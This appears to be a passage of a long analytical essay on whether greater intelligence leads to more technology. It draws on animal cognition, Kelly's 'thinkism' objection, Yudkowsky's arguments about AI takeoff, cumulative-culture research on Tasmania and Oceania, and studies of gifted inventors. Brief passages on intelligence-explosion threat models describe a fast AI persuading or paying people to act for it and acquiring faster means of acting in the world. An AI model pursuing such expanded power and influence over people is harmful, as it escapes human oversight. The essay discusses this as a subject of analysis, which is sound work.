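Each bottlenose dolphin also develops its own *signature whistle* early in life. In 2006 Vincent Janik and colleagues played dolphins artificial whistles that had the pitch pattern of a particular animal's signature but not its voice. The dolphins still tended to respond more strongly to the signatures of relatives, so the pattern alone identifies the animal. Stephanie King and Janik reported in 2013 that wild dolphins often called back when they heard copies of their own signatures. These whistles work somewhat like names, but nobody has shown that dolphins combine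 them into anything like a sentence.

Captive dolphins can learn to understand simple sentences. In Hawaii in the early 1980s, Louis Herman's team taught one dolphin a language of gestures and another a language of sounds. Both dolphins could follow new instructions, including ones whose meaning depended on word order. Mortensen and colleagues also mention evidence that dolphins recognize themselves in mirrors and can compare quantities.

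Dolphins do less well at working out where a hidden object has gone. In the hardest version of the test, a person puts a toy in a container, moves the container and secretly empties it elsewhere, so the animal has to infer where the toy is. Manger cites dolphins' failure at this level as a reason to doubt that they are unusually intelligent. Chimpanzees generally do better, but dolphins seldom see one object carry another out of sight in the ocean, so the test may favour animals with hands.

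Elephants have excellent long-term memories, but *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* rates them below chimpanzees at using tools and recognizing themselves in mirrors. None of these results suggests that dolphins or elephants think at near the human level. The tests are too few and too varied to rank either animal precisely against apes.

### Lack of ability or lack of opportunity

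Dolphins may lack technology because they lack the mental property that made human technology possible. If so, they are like chimpanzees in this respect, and the argument about AI predicts that they would build little. Alternatively, dolphins may be intelligent enough but have no means of building. They have no hands and little to build with, and they cannot light a fire under water, so they could not bake clay or smelt metal however well they understood the chemistry.

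Elephants help test the second explanation. They live on land, among wood and stone, in places where grass fires are common, and their trunks can lift a log or pick up a single piece of fruit. Yet they have no more technology than dolphins. A trunk is not as good as a pair of hands, since making a stone tool usually means holding one stone still while striking it with another. But if elephants were nearly as intelligent as people, we would expect them to have made more use of their trunks and the materials around them.

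Chimpanzees make both explanations hard to test, because they have hands and live on land, yet their best tools are hammers and sticks. If dolphins are about as intelligent as chimpanzees, we would expect them to have almost no technology even if they had hands. A dolphin's body would certainly prevent it from making a steam engine, but its mind probably would too. Dolphins would be strong evidence against the argument only if they thought nearly as well as people do.

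We could look for achievements that do not require hands. Dolphins with human minds could not smelt copper, but they could probably tell each other how to find fish, teach their young systematically, and improve their hunting methods over centuries. If biologists found traditions that grew steadily more complicated, the case that dolphins are highly intelligent but held back by their bodies would be much stronger. The sponge technique is the right kind of evidence, but there is no sign that it has improved.

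*Limits to Learning*, an essay on AI, suggests that timing explains the difference. In its account, corvids, parrots, elephants, dolphins and apes all reached a similar level of intelligence, but humans were the first to accumulate culture, and cultural change is so fast that no other species has had time to catch up. This could explain why no second species has built cities in the last 10,000 years, but not why whales didn't start accumulating culture before humans did. Manger dates the enlargement of whale brains to about 32 million years ago, long before humans existed. Dolphins had far more time than our ancestors did, so either something else must have stopped them or accumulating culture must depend on a very rare accident.

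### How the argument becomes circular

It is tempting to use the missing technology itself as evidence that dolphins are not very intelligent:

1. Dolphins have no advanced technology.
2. Therefore dolphins are not highly intelligent.
3. Therefore no highly intelligent species lacks advanced technology.
4. Therefore high intelligence brings advanced technology.

Step 2 is a good inference only if we already accept step 4. If we reason this way, no animal could ever count against the argument, because we would call any animal without technology unintelligent. People who argue the opposite often make a similar mistake by assuming that brain size measures intelligence. They infer from a whale's huge brain that it must be very intelligent, and then conclude that intelligence doesn't bring technology.

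Yudkowsky's more formal definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization", avoids part of the problem. *Optimization* means steering the future towards preferred outcomes. A chess program does this on a chessboard, and an intelligent mind does it in many domains without using much computation. The definition doesn't mention technology, and good solutions of any kind count, such as a persuasive argument or an improved circuit diagram.

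But a body still affects how well a mind can steer the future. If one of two equally good engineers is paralysed and unable to communicate, only the other can get a bridge built. Judging them by results would make the paralysed engineer look less intelligent, although both have the same ideas. To compare their minds, or those of a dolphin and a person, we would have to give both problems whose answers they can express equally easily.

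Yudkowsky writes that if something is powerful enough to build a Dyson sphere (a vast structure that would capture most of a star's energy), we can call it intelligent or not as we please. This is reasonable if we only want to know whether such a machine would be dangerous. But the comparison with animals is supposed to help us predict whether better thinking will lead to that kind of power, so we have to measure the two separately.

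### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

A machine that thought very well but could act only slowly could face a difficulty similar to a dolphin's. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no mind could work out how the human body ages just by reading and thinking about all the existing research, because that research does not contain the necessary facts. Somebody has to do the experiments, and the results can take months or years because cells grow and divide at their own pace. He says that physicists a thousand times as intelligent as today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a particle collider.

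He expects the same limit to apply to simulations. A model of a cell can run faster than a real cell only by leaving something out, and we have to test the model against reality to find out whether the missing part matters. He accepts that AI will greatly speed up science but claims that it will not deliver instant solutions.

*Limits to Learning* makes a related argument about trial and error. AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program, surpassed centuries of human experience at the game within days because it could generate its own data by playing against itself, and the rules of Go determined exactly who had won. Practice in the physical world is neither unlimited nor free. The engineers who put people on the Moon were very capable, but they also had a budget that let them fail repeatedly and learn from it. *Limits to Learning* asks whether you would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate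 access to every research paper of the next fifty years. Most scientists would probably choose the papers, which shows how valuable other people's experiments are. But those papers would also contain fifty years of other people's thinking, so the choice doesn't show whether experiments or thinking is scarcer.

One of the essay's own examples suggests that thinking is sometimes what limits invention. Einstein never thought of putting wheels on his suitcase, and the essay's explanation is that useful new ideas are extremely hard to find. But wheels and suitcases were both familiar, and nobody needed a new instrument or years of data to combine them. If people can miss something like that, a better mind might find many inventions using only what is already known.

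Kelly is right that experiments are necessary, but a better mind might need far fewer of them. Suppose one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain parasite, each test takes a year, and a laboratory can run ten tests at a time. Testing the compounds separately takes about 50 years on average. A cleverer approach is to number the compounds in binary, which takes ten digits, and make ten mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the compounds don't interfere with one another, the pattern of successes and failures after one year gives the number of the right compound.

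In this example, better thinking makes the discovery about fifty times as fast. Further thinking won't shorten that final year unless the researchers can replace the test with a quicker one or already know enough to predict the result.

### Yudkowsky's reply and its weak points

Yudkowsky accepts that some fields, such as astronomy and high-energy physics, depend mainly on their instruments. If astronomers thought twice as fast, he writes, they would just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. But mathematicians need almost nothing except time to think, and he believes most fields are closer to mathematics than to astronomy. His evidence is that most laboratories close at night. If equipment were the limit, the owners would run it around the clock, as they do with telescopes and particle accelerators. He concludes that the researchers are the limit, because the laboratories close so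 that they can sleep.

He also argues that the balance would change once thinking became fast. There is little reason now to build a robot arm that can do a thousand experiments an hour, because a human would still have to think about the results. If slow tools became the main obstacle, investors would fund faster ones. He compares a fast AI system to a high-speed civilization "trapped in a box with slow Internet access", rather than a helpless spirit in a locked room. It would learn everything it could from existing data and use its limited access to the world to get faster ways of acting.

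The argument from closed laboratories is weaker than it seems. A laboratory that is open for 40 of the 168 hours in a week could run about four times as long, which suggests that faster researchers could get perhaps four times as much out of the equipment, not a thousand times. Researchers also do a lot of the physical work, such as preparing samples and looking after animals, and this stops when they go home. Many experiments continue overnight, and a closed laboratory may contain cell cultures that nobody can make grow faster.

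A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law shows how much the slow part matters. If a share *f* of a project's time goes on thinking, and thinking becomes *k* times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

If thinking takes half of a project's time, the project can go at most twice as fast, however large *k* is. If thinking takes 90% of the time, it can go at most ten times as fast. To gain more, the machine has to shorten the rest of the work by designing better experiments or getting better tools.

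Yudkowsky recognizes that new sensors and manipulators are slow to build compared with rewriting a program, and he says this delay could prevent a very sudden takeoff. He also grants that a superintelligence dropped into the thirteenth century, with no knowledge of physics or chemistry, might need a long time to make advanced tools. He thinks the modern world is different because it already has huge stores of data and companies that make proteins to order. These resources are also the main reason not to compare a machine too closely with a dolphin, since a machine that can communicate with people can pay or persuade them to do things for it.

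He relied heavily on one example, predicting the three-dimensional shape a protein folds into. He wrote in 2013 that if thinking alone could solve this problem, *molecular nanotechnology* (machines that build things molecule by molecule) would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved it for single proteins in 2020. It can predict in minutes or hours a shape that might take a laboratory months to determine, which supports his view that computation can replace many experiments. But it learned from about 170,000 structures that researchers had determined in laboratories over several decades, and molecular nanotechnology has not followed.

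This is not a decisive test, because AlphaFold only predicts protein shapes, and Yudkowsky imagined a mind that could also plan and direct all the later steps. Still, he chose protein folding as an obstacle whose removal would quickly lead to much faster tools, and removing it left most of the work to do.

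## Equal brains, unequal tools: human societies

It is hard to tell whether dolphins lack technology because of their minds or because of their flippers. People in all human societies, by contrast, have the same hands and, as far as anyone has shown, the same brains. Yet when European explorers came to Tasmania in the eighteenth century, they had ocean-going ships, while the Tasmanians had about two dozen kinds of tool. Brains cannot explain that difference. Some anthropologists go further and say that individual brains explain surprisingly little of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, because human technology comes from cumulative culture rather than brilliant individuals. This explanation is the strongest rival to premise 2.

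### When technology arrived

People began farming roughly 12,000 years ago, writing a little over 5,000 years ago, and running factories on steam about 250 years ago. *Homo sapiens* therefore lived entirely by hunting and gathering for 96% of its roughly 300,000 years.

The slow rounding of the brain may have improved thinking before that, but better brains are a poor explanation for farming. People in the Near East, China, New Guinea and the Americas began farming independently within several thousand years of each other, although their ancestors had lived apart for far longer. A single helpful mutation could hardly have reached all of them in time, whereas the end of the last ice age affected everyone. Industry spread even faster, much too fast for genetic change to explain. Japan, for example, opened its first railway in 1872 and launched a home-built battleship in 1906.

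The philosopher Kim Sterelny (2011), in *From hominins to humans*, argues against a late mental breakthrough on similar grounds. Sophisticated behaviour appears and then vanishes in the archaeological record, both before and after the supposed breakthrough, and a new kind of brain would not come and go like that. He thinks people needed to pass on what they knew reliably enough for it to build up.

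Steady growth in knowledge can also look like a sudden late surge. Suppose useful knowledge grew by 0.1% in each 20-year generation. After 15,000 generations, or 300,000 years, it would have grown about three million-fold, with half of the growth in the last 14,000 years. The real record is much less smooth, but a late rise in technology does not by itself require a late change in the mind.

Comparing societies with equal brains can prove that culture makes an enormous difference, but not that brains matter little, because it can't show what a better brain would do with the same culture. Similarly, if all the runners in a race wear the same shoes, the shoes can't explain who won, but the race also can't show how much faster they would run in better ones.

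### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the case for individual intelligence in *The cognitive niche*. Plants and animals defend themselves with poison, armour and speed, which improve only over many generations. Humans reason about cause and effect, so they can invent a trap or a way of removing a poison within a lifetime, long before their prey can evolve a response.

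Pinker's best example is how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. They recognize an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance, fill it with smoke from burning termite nest, seal the other exits and listen for movement underground. Once, after several holes turned up nothing, a hunter tied a knot in a vine, pushed it into the burrow and twirled it while his companions listened for the noise. He then laid the vine on the ground above the burrow to show them where to dig, and they found the animal on the first attempt. Some of this knowledge came from earlier generations, but the hunters seem to have worked out some of it on the spot. Pinker accepts that learning from others is important, and thinks that know-how, language and cooperation evolved together because each makes the other two more valuable.

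Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that nobody is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat, though they accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning. Their example is being stranded on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November. Hunting caribou there requires a powerful bow, and the only materials are driftwood, horn and antler. The Inuit made short bows that were thin from front to back, wide in the middle and curved away from the archer, which stores more energy. They lashed a web of sinew to the back to stop the wood from breaking, probably because no glue would hold in the cold and damp. A stranded person would also need the lamp, the snow house, the harpoon and five layers of footwear.

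British sailors went through something like this by accident. Sir John Franklin's 1845 expedition became trapped in the ice off the island, and everyone died despite having two ships, a large library and three years' food. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there in the early 1900s, learned from the local Netsilik people how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and then completed the Northwest Passage.

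Franklin's men and the Inuit differed in more than their tools. Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed, while the Inuit lived in small groups. Boyd and his colleagues call the island rich in animals, but they also describe the region as unproductive even by Arctic standards. Hunger and scurvy, and perhaps lead poisoning from the tinned food, probably made it harder for Franklin's men to think. Amundsen's success also shows how much a human brain can take in, since his crew learned in two winters what the Netsilik had built up over centuries.

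The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test, because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed their older and more knowledgeable members, who were buried with their belongings. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows or the three-pronged spears they had used for fishing, although char were plentiful in the streams. They remembered these tools, but nobody managed to recreate them for about 40 years, and the population fell. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools immediately, so they can't have lacked the need or the materials. This seems to be the best single piece of evidence that ordinary human intelligence may not be enough to build a tool, even when people have a clear idea of what to build.

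### Why copying alone would not help

Boyd and colleagues show that copying can save individuals effort without making the population better off. Suppose the right hunting technique yields 10 units of food, but working it out takes effort equivalent to 4, leaving a net gain of 6. A copier avoids that effort and gets the full 10 if the technique still suits the conditions, but nothing if it doesn't. While copiers are rare, they mostly copy people who have just worked the technique out, so they do better and copying spreads. Copiers then start copying other copiers, and their techniques go out of date as the climate changes or people move. Copying stops spreading when copiers are right only 60% of the time, because they then also average 6 units, which is what everyone would get if nobody copied.

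Culture therefore has to help people find better techniques, not just ones that take less effort. People can think for themselves when a problem is easy and copy when it is hard. They can start from a bow that others have already improved instead of from nothing, and a small random change to that bow has nearly an even chance of helping. They can also copy several successful people at once. Someone who copies the shape of a bow from the best bowmaker and the sinew lashing from the best hunter in the next settlement might make the best bow yet, without understanding why it works.

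If this is how technology improves, people should often use things they don't understand, and they do. Women in Fiji avoid certain fish while pregnant or breastfeeding. The taboo covers the species most likely to carry a dangerous toxin, but the women give quite different reasons for it. In the Amazon, according to Holmes, people scrape, grate, soak and boil manioc roots, then leave them for two days, which removes the cyanide. Few of these people have ever seen anyone poisoned. But the inventors of a recipe may have had a reason for it that people today don't know. The manioc recipe, for example, could have begun with someone who noticed which roots made people ill.

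Boyd and his colleagues' own account of the kayak keel shows that invention can mix reasoning with accident. In 1824 a West Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to fire a gun from his kayak, which veered off course whenever he stopped paddling to aim. He tried trailing a line behind it, which failed. He then attached a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder, but the plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him badly and hid their crude rudders below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden rudders turned out to work, and over the next fifty years hunters refined them into the modern keel. The decisive step was an accident, but Reimer had started the process by thinking about what was wrong with his kayak and what might fix it.

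The theory also reverses the usual explanation for human brains. *The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes that advanced human thinking evolved because selection favored passing on culture. Boyd and his colleagues likewise suggest that large brains became worthwhile because there was so much to learn. On that account, the property in premise 2 is real, but it evolved for learning what other people had discovered.

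### Can a design improve without understanding?

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this directly in 2019. They gave volunteers a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a sloping track as fast as possible. Moving the weights changes how hard it is to get the wheel spinning and how much gravity helps it at the start. The volunteers worked in chains of five. Each person had five attempts, then passed their last two arrangements and the resulting speeds to the next person.

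The wheels got considerably faster along the chains. The researchers tested understanding by showing people pairs of wheels and asking which would roll faster, and later people in a chain did no better than earlier ones. In a second version, people could also write a theory for the next person. The theories didn't improve the wheels and mostly led people to explore fewer arrangements, because a theory about one of the two effects drew attention away from the other.

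François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, and his colleagues disagree. They argue that social learning supplies ideas, but that people need *technical reasoning*, the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects, to use and improve them. In 2021 they published a partial replication of the wheel experiment in which understanding increased along with speed. Designs improved as they passed from person to person in both experiments, but understanding grew only in the replication. That growth might be a result of inheriting a better wheel, not the cause of the improvement.

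The task also suits blind improvement unusually well. The wheel has only four parts to adjust, each attempt takes moments, and the track measures its speed exactly. A rocket has many thousands of parts, and a random change to one usually achieves nothing or destroys the rocket. People probably improved bows and kayaks much as the volunteers improved the wheel, but it is hard to see how anyone could have reached the Moon that way. The wheel experiment therefore explains much more of the technology of our species' first 290,000 years than of the last 300.

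### What Tasmania lost

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) argues that the Tasmanians then slowly lost much of their technology. At a site called Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Warm fitted clothing, which people elsewhere made with tools of this kind, apparently disappeared too. Fish bones vanish from the record about 3,800 years ago, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. Across the strait, Aboriginal Australians had almost everything the Tasmanians had, plus hundreds of other specialised tools.

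Henrich's explanation is that there were too few Tasmanians. In his model, everyone in a population of *N* people tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or experiment, and a larger population contains more of these lucky few. The average skill changes in each generation by

−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *α* is how far a typical copy falls short of the original and *β* is how widely the copies vary. Skill improves if this is positive and decays if it is negative, so a population can keep a skill only if *N* is larger than

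*e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

About 620 people are enough to keep improving a fairly simple skill (*α*/*β* = 7), while a harder one (*α*/*β* = 9) requires about 4,500. An isolated island of 4,000 people would therefore keep improving the simple skill while slowly losing the harder one.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how heavily cumulative culture depends, at least in this model, on how good individual brains are. People who cite the model against the importance of intelligence tend to miss this. Suppose people became slightly better at working out what an expert is doing, so that *α* fell by 22% and *α*/*β* dropped from 9 to 7. The population needed for the harder skill would fall from 4,500 to 620, so a modest gain in individual learning has the same effect as a sevenfold increase in population.

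Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the history. They say bone points are the only artefacts that the Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and that these are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which are all harder to make. Henrich himself mentions a suggestion that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, though he asks why seal bones continue in the record after the fish bones stop.

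They also object that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best expert on the island, and that a population that is losing a skill can simply practise more. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the expert only a fraction *p* of the time, skill changes *p* times as fast, but the critical population is the same. The model fails only if nobody ever learns from experts. They added that children in the societies concerned usually start by learning from their parents and then switch to someone better. Their case is the stronger one on this point. But the Tasmanian evidence, which they left for another paper, remains thin. People who stopped making a simple tool could have lost the skill, or they could have decided the tool wasn't worth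 the trouble.

### Population and toolkits

If larger populations sustain more technology, the pattern should show up across many societies. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, studied ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. Islands suit the question because the sea limits how much people can learn from their neighbours. Kline and Boyd counted the kinds of tool each group used for fishing and gathering seafood, and how many parts each tool had. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, and a baited crab trap with a lever has sixteen.

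The smaller populations generally had simpler equipment. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. The Trobriand Islands were an exception. They had about 8,000 people and plenty of contact with others but only 19 kinds of tool, fewer than the 22 on much smaller Tikopia. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only between five and six times as many kinds of tool, or roughly a quarter more for each doubling of the population. Adding brains of the same quality brings more technology here, but much less than in proportion.

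*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* finds a similar pattern in 40 small-scale farming and herding societies. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39% of the variation in their total number of parts. The risk of running out of food, a leading alternative explanation, had no independent effect.

Among hunter-gatherers, by contrast, the richness of toolkits mostly follows the risk in the environment, since specialised tools are a kind of insurance against going hungry, according to *Tool use as adaptation*, a commentary on this research. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population with at least one other possible cause. Only two supported population, and neither accounted for specialisation. A large society can support full-time boatbuilders who get very good at one thing, which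 would raise the number of tools even if the number of learners made no difference.

Henrich and colleagues reply that most of the negative studies measured the wrong population. The theory depends on the number of people who share ideas, and mainland hunter-gatherers who visit and marry their neighbours may belong to a much larger pool than a census of one group suggests. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless someone first measures the contact between groups, since any small group with elaborate tools might have had unrecorded contact with others. Both teams are also defending their own work. Collard led several of the negative studies, and Kline, Boyd and Derex are among those who signed the reply. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* is more critical of the theory than either team and argues that even the Tasmanian and Pacific data do not fit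 the model.

### Experiments on group size

Derex and colleagues had studied the question in the laboratory in 2013. They put players of a computer game into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed everyone how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. In each of 15 rounds, players chose which of the two to make, earned points according to how good it was, and could see how others in their group had made theirs. The larger groups were more likely to keep both skills and to improve on what they had seen. The smaller groups often lost the ability to make a good net, much as Henrich's model predicts.

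*Complexity and technological evolution* objects that the game tests whether groups can hold on to a complicated technology that someone has already demonstrated, so it doesn't show that larger groups invent more complicated things. The result of *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* is even harder to reconcile with the idea that larger groups develop better technology. In that experiment, people made paper planes after seeing the designs of one, two or four people from the previous generation. The planes flew further over the generations when people had one predecessor, but did not improve when they had two or four. Even with one predecessor, the improvement was about as large as that of people who practised alone.

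The likely reason is that four planes were too many to keep in mind, so people could not pick out and copy the features that mattered. Derex's players had an easier job because the game told them how well each design had scored. More teachers help only a learner who can tell which of them is worth copying and remember what they did, so how much a group gains from its size again depends on its members' ability.

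### Geniuses and Butterflies

In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich illustrates the value of being well connected with an imaginary contest between two groups, Geniuses and Butterflies. Each Genius has a 0.1 chance of inventing a certain thing alone, and one friend to learn from. Each Butterfly has only a 0.001 chance of inventing it, but has ten friends. In both groups, a friend who has the invention passes it on half the time.

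Let *q* be the share of Geniuses who end up with the invention. A Genius either invents it or, with the remaining probability of 0.9, has to get it from a friend, who has it with probability *q* and passes it on half the time:

*q* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5*q*

This gives *q* = 0.1/0.55, or about 18%. A Butterfly who fails to invent it misses out only if all ten friends fail to pass it on:

*q* = 0.001 + 0.999 × (1 − (1 − 0.5*q*)^10)

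The solution is about 99.9%. Nearly every Butterfly has the invention, and hardly any of them could have come up with it.

The outcome depends on whether each person who has the invention passes it on to more than one other person on average. Someone with ten friends and a 50% chance of passing it to each will pass it to five on average, so the invention spreads until almost everyone has it. With one friend the average is a half, and the invention soon dies out. The Geniuses could avoid this with far fewer friends than the Butterflies have. With three friends each, about 81% of them would have the invention.

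Humans have had to trade these advantages off to some extent, because nobody can be in ten conversations at once. A group of AI systems might have both, since developers can make as many copies of a capable system as they have computers to run, and the copies can send each other whatever they find. If we give the Geniuses ten friends each, 99.91% of them end up with the invention, compared with 99.90% of the Butterflies. Their extra intelligence therefore adds almost nothing to the share who have this invention, but it makes original inventions a hundred times as frequent, since one in ten Geniuses invents it independently, against one in a thousand Butterflies.

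That hardly matters if the invention is easy, since the group needs only one inventor, but it matters a great deal if the invention is hard. If each Butterfly has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it and each Genius has a one-in-ten-thousand chance, then the chance that anybody in a group of 1,000 finds it is about 0.1% for Butterflies and 9.5% for Geniuses. The original calculation leaves out this difference because it assumes a population so large that somebody always makes the invention, and measures only how far it spreads. If a civilisation already spreads ideas well, its further progress depends mainly on how often someone has a new one.

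### Critics who apply the theory to AI

In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued that most human intelligence sits outside the brain, in books, tools, language and institutions. He saw the individual brain as one small part of a much larger system that solves problems. He reasoned that since no person has ever designed a mind better than their own, we should not expect a single AI system to do it either. He expected civilisation as a whole to build better AI gradually, because it has always needed more and more effort to keep up its rate of progress.

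David Chapman thinks the huge increase in human power since the Industrial Revolution almost certainly did not come from any increase in innate intelligence. He complains that writers on AI risk rarely say which powers a superintelligence would have or how it would get them. In his view, what intelligence contributes to science and technology is mostly unknown.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a practical conclusion from the same facts. People today are biologically nearly the same as people before civilisation, but their knowledge, tools and institutions let them change the planet's climate. Compared with their ancestors, they already look superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer to talk about power rather than intelligence, and would focus on limiting what AI systems can do in the world. They also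 expect people who use AI to become more capable.

In a reply to Chollet the same year, Yudkowsky argued that if people's abilities came mostly from civilisation, chimpanzees should gain them from it too. A chimpanzee in a human home or a laboratory has the same books and tools around it, but it can't use them to do science. Something in the human brain lets people draw on accumulated knowledge, and a different brain might draw on it better than ours does.

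Home-raised chimpanzees learned so little that the first half of this reply is hard to dispute. That half rules out any theory on which culture replaces individual ability. But Chollet doesn't really need such a theory. He could say that a brain has to be good enough to take part in civilisation, that human brains are, and that being better than this adds little. Chimpanzees can't help us decide whether he would be right, because their brains aren't good enough to take part.

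More useful evidence comes from the knowledge that humans have written down but not used. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers described how fish oil affects the blood, and another described what is wrong with the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder that makes the fingers go cold and white. The two matched, but the two groups of researchers did not read each other's work, and nobody had connected the findings even though they had been in print for years. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help, and a small clinical trial later gave him some support.

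## Gifted individuals: does higher ability mean more invention?

Studying gifted people tests more directly whether extra ability still helps someone who can already take part in civilisation. People in the same country have the same kind of body and can draw on the same stock of knowledge, but they differ greatly in how well they solve problems. If ability stops mattering above a certain level, people with exceptional test scores should invent hardly more than people with fairly good ones.

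Clever children also tend to have educated parents and good schools, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of ability on invention. To address this, researchers have followed children who are all very able, compared people with the same degrees, and compared brothers.

### Twelve-year-olds who took the SAT

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) began in the United States in 1971 and has recruited more than 5,000 people, according to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*. Most took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, at about twelve, when the ablest students' scores are as spread out as those of ordinary seventeen-year-olds. By seventeen, nearly all of the ablest students score close to the maximum, so their scores can't be used to distinguish them.

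Park (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, looked at 2,409 participants at least 25 years after the test. All had been in the top 1% for their age. Together they had 817 patents, and about 7% of them had at least one, compared with roughly 1% of American adults. Ability also mattered within the group. The patent holders' combined maths and verbal scores were at least 0.68 standard deviations above the average for everyone else. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and equals 15 points on most IQ tests.)

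The kind of ability mattered as well. Patent holders had averaged 626 in maths and 471 in the verbal section, while people who later published novels and other literary work had averaged 561 and 567, a slightly higher total. Participants who became science and engineering professors at leading universities had averaged 697 and 534, much higher than the patent holders. Patents therefore probably understate what the ablest people contribute. One participant, for example, had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and mathematicians rarely patent their work.

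*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) tested whether high scores lead to patents only because they get people into graduate school, by comparing participants with the same highest degree. At the bachelor's, master's and doctoral levels alike, the share with a patent or scientific publication rose with early maths score. The comparison does not hold education completely constant, because two people with doctorates may have had very different training. But it could also understate the effect of ability if people with lower scores need more determination to finish a doctorate.

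*Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) rejects the idea that ability stops mattering above a certain level, although it finds that interests and preferences about how to live also affect people's careers. All these studies come from one research group at Vanderbilt University and rely largely on the same participants, so they do not independently confirm each other.

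The chance of holding a patent does not seem to rise sharply at the very top of the ability range. Makel et al. (2016), in *When lightning strikes twice*, followed 259 people whom Duke University had identified as children with IQs of at least 160, or roughly one child in 10,000. By age 40, 37% had doctorates but only 9% held patents, not much more than the 7% in Park's sample, most of whom were far less exceptional. However, the two samples differ in other ways, and a count of patent holders cannot show whether the ablest people made more important inventions.

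Critics say talent searches such as these overlook many children with high potential, especially in poor and rural districts (Nature, 2016). The findings mostly concern children who had adults looking out for their talents.

### Finnish conscripts and American families

Finland tests most of its young men when they begin military service, so researchers there don't have to rely on talent searches. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017), in *The social origins and IQ of inventors*, linked the results to European patent records. They used the part of the test in which conscripts choose the missing piece of a visual pattern, since schooling probably affects it less than the verbal and numerical parts. Men with the very highest scores were five to six times as likely to invent as men with middling scores. The link remained when the researchers compared brothers close in age to account for family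 background.

They estimated that if every man had been in the top tenth of test scores, the share who became inventors would have been 183% higher, or nearly three times as large. If every man had had a father in the top tenth of incomes, the share would have been only about 30% higher. But these estimates are for individuals in Finland as it is. Men with high scores may become inventors partly because they get research jobs that would otherwise have gone to someone else, and the number of those jobs would not automatically triple if everyone scored highly.

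Family income and exposure to inventors also seem to affect who becomes an inventor. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) used patent and tax records for 1.2 million inventors and found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half. According to NBER's *Nature Versus Nurture*, maths scores at about age eight explain less than a third of the gap between rich and poor. Children who grew up around inventors were more likely to become inventors themselves, and tended to work on the same kind of technology.

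These results are compatible because they answer different questions. If rich and poor children had exactly the same distribution of scores, scores would explain none of the gap in invention between them, even if all the inventors in both groups came from the top tenth. LSE Business Review's *Exposure to innovation influences who becomes an inventor* (2018) reports that American children with top maths scores were much more likely to invent, but only if their families had high incomes. Aghion and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern in Finland. Having a rich father instead of a poor one would add more than three times as much to the chance of inventing for a boy with a top score as for a boy with an average one.

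The difference between the sexes is further evidence that ability is not enough. In *Parental Education and Invention*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023) found that 1.2% of the men and 0.15% of the women in a sample of 1.45 million Finns were inventors. In Park's gifted sample, 10.6% of the men and 1.3% of the women had patents. The gifted men had scored 0.4 standard deviations higher than the gifted women, far too little to explain an eightfold difference.

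| Groups compared | How many times as likely to invent |
|---|---|
| Finnish men with top scores vs average scores | 5–6 |
| Finnish men vs women | 8 |
| Gifted American men vs women (SMPY) | 8 |
| Finns with the richest vs the poorest parents | about 10 |
| Americans from the richest 1% of families vs the poorer half | 10 |

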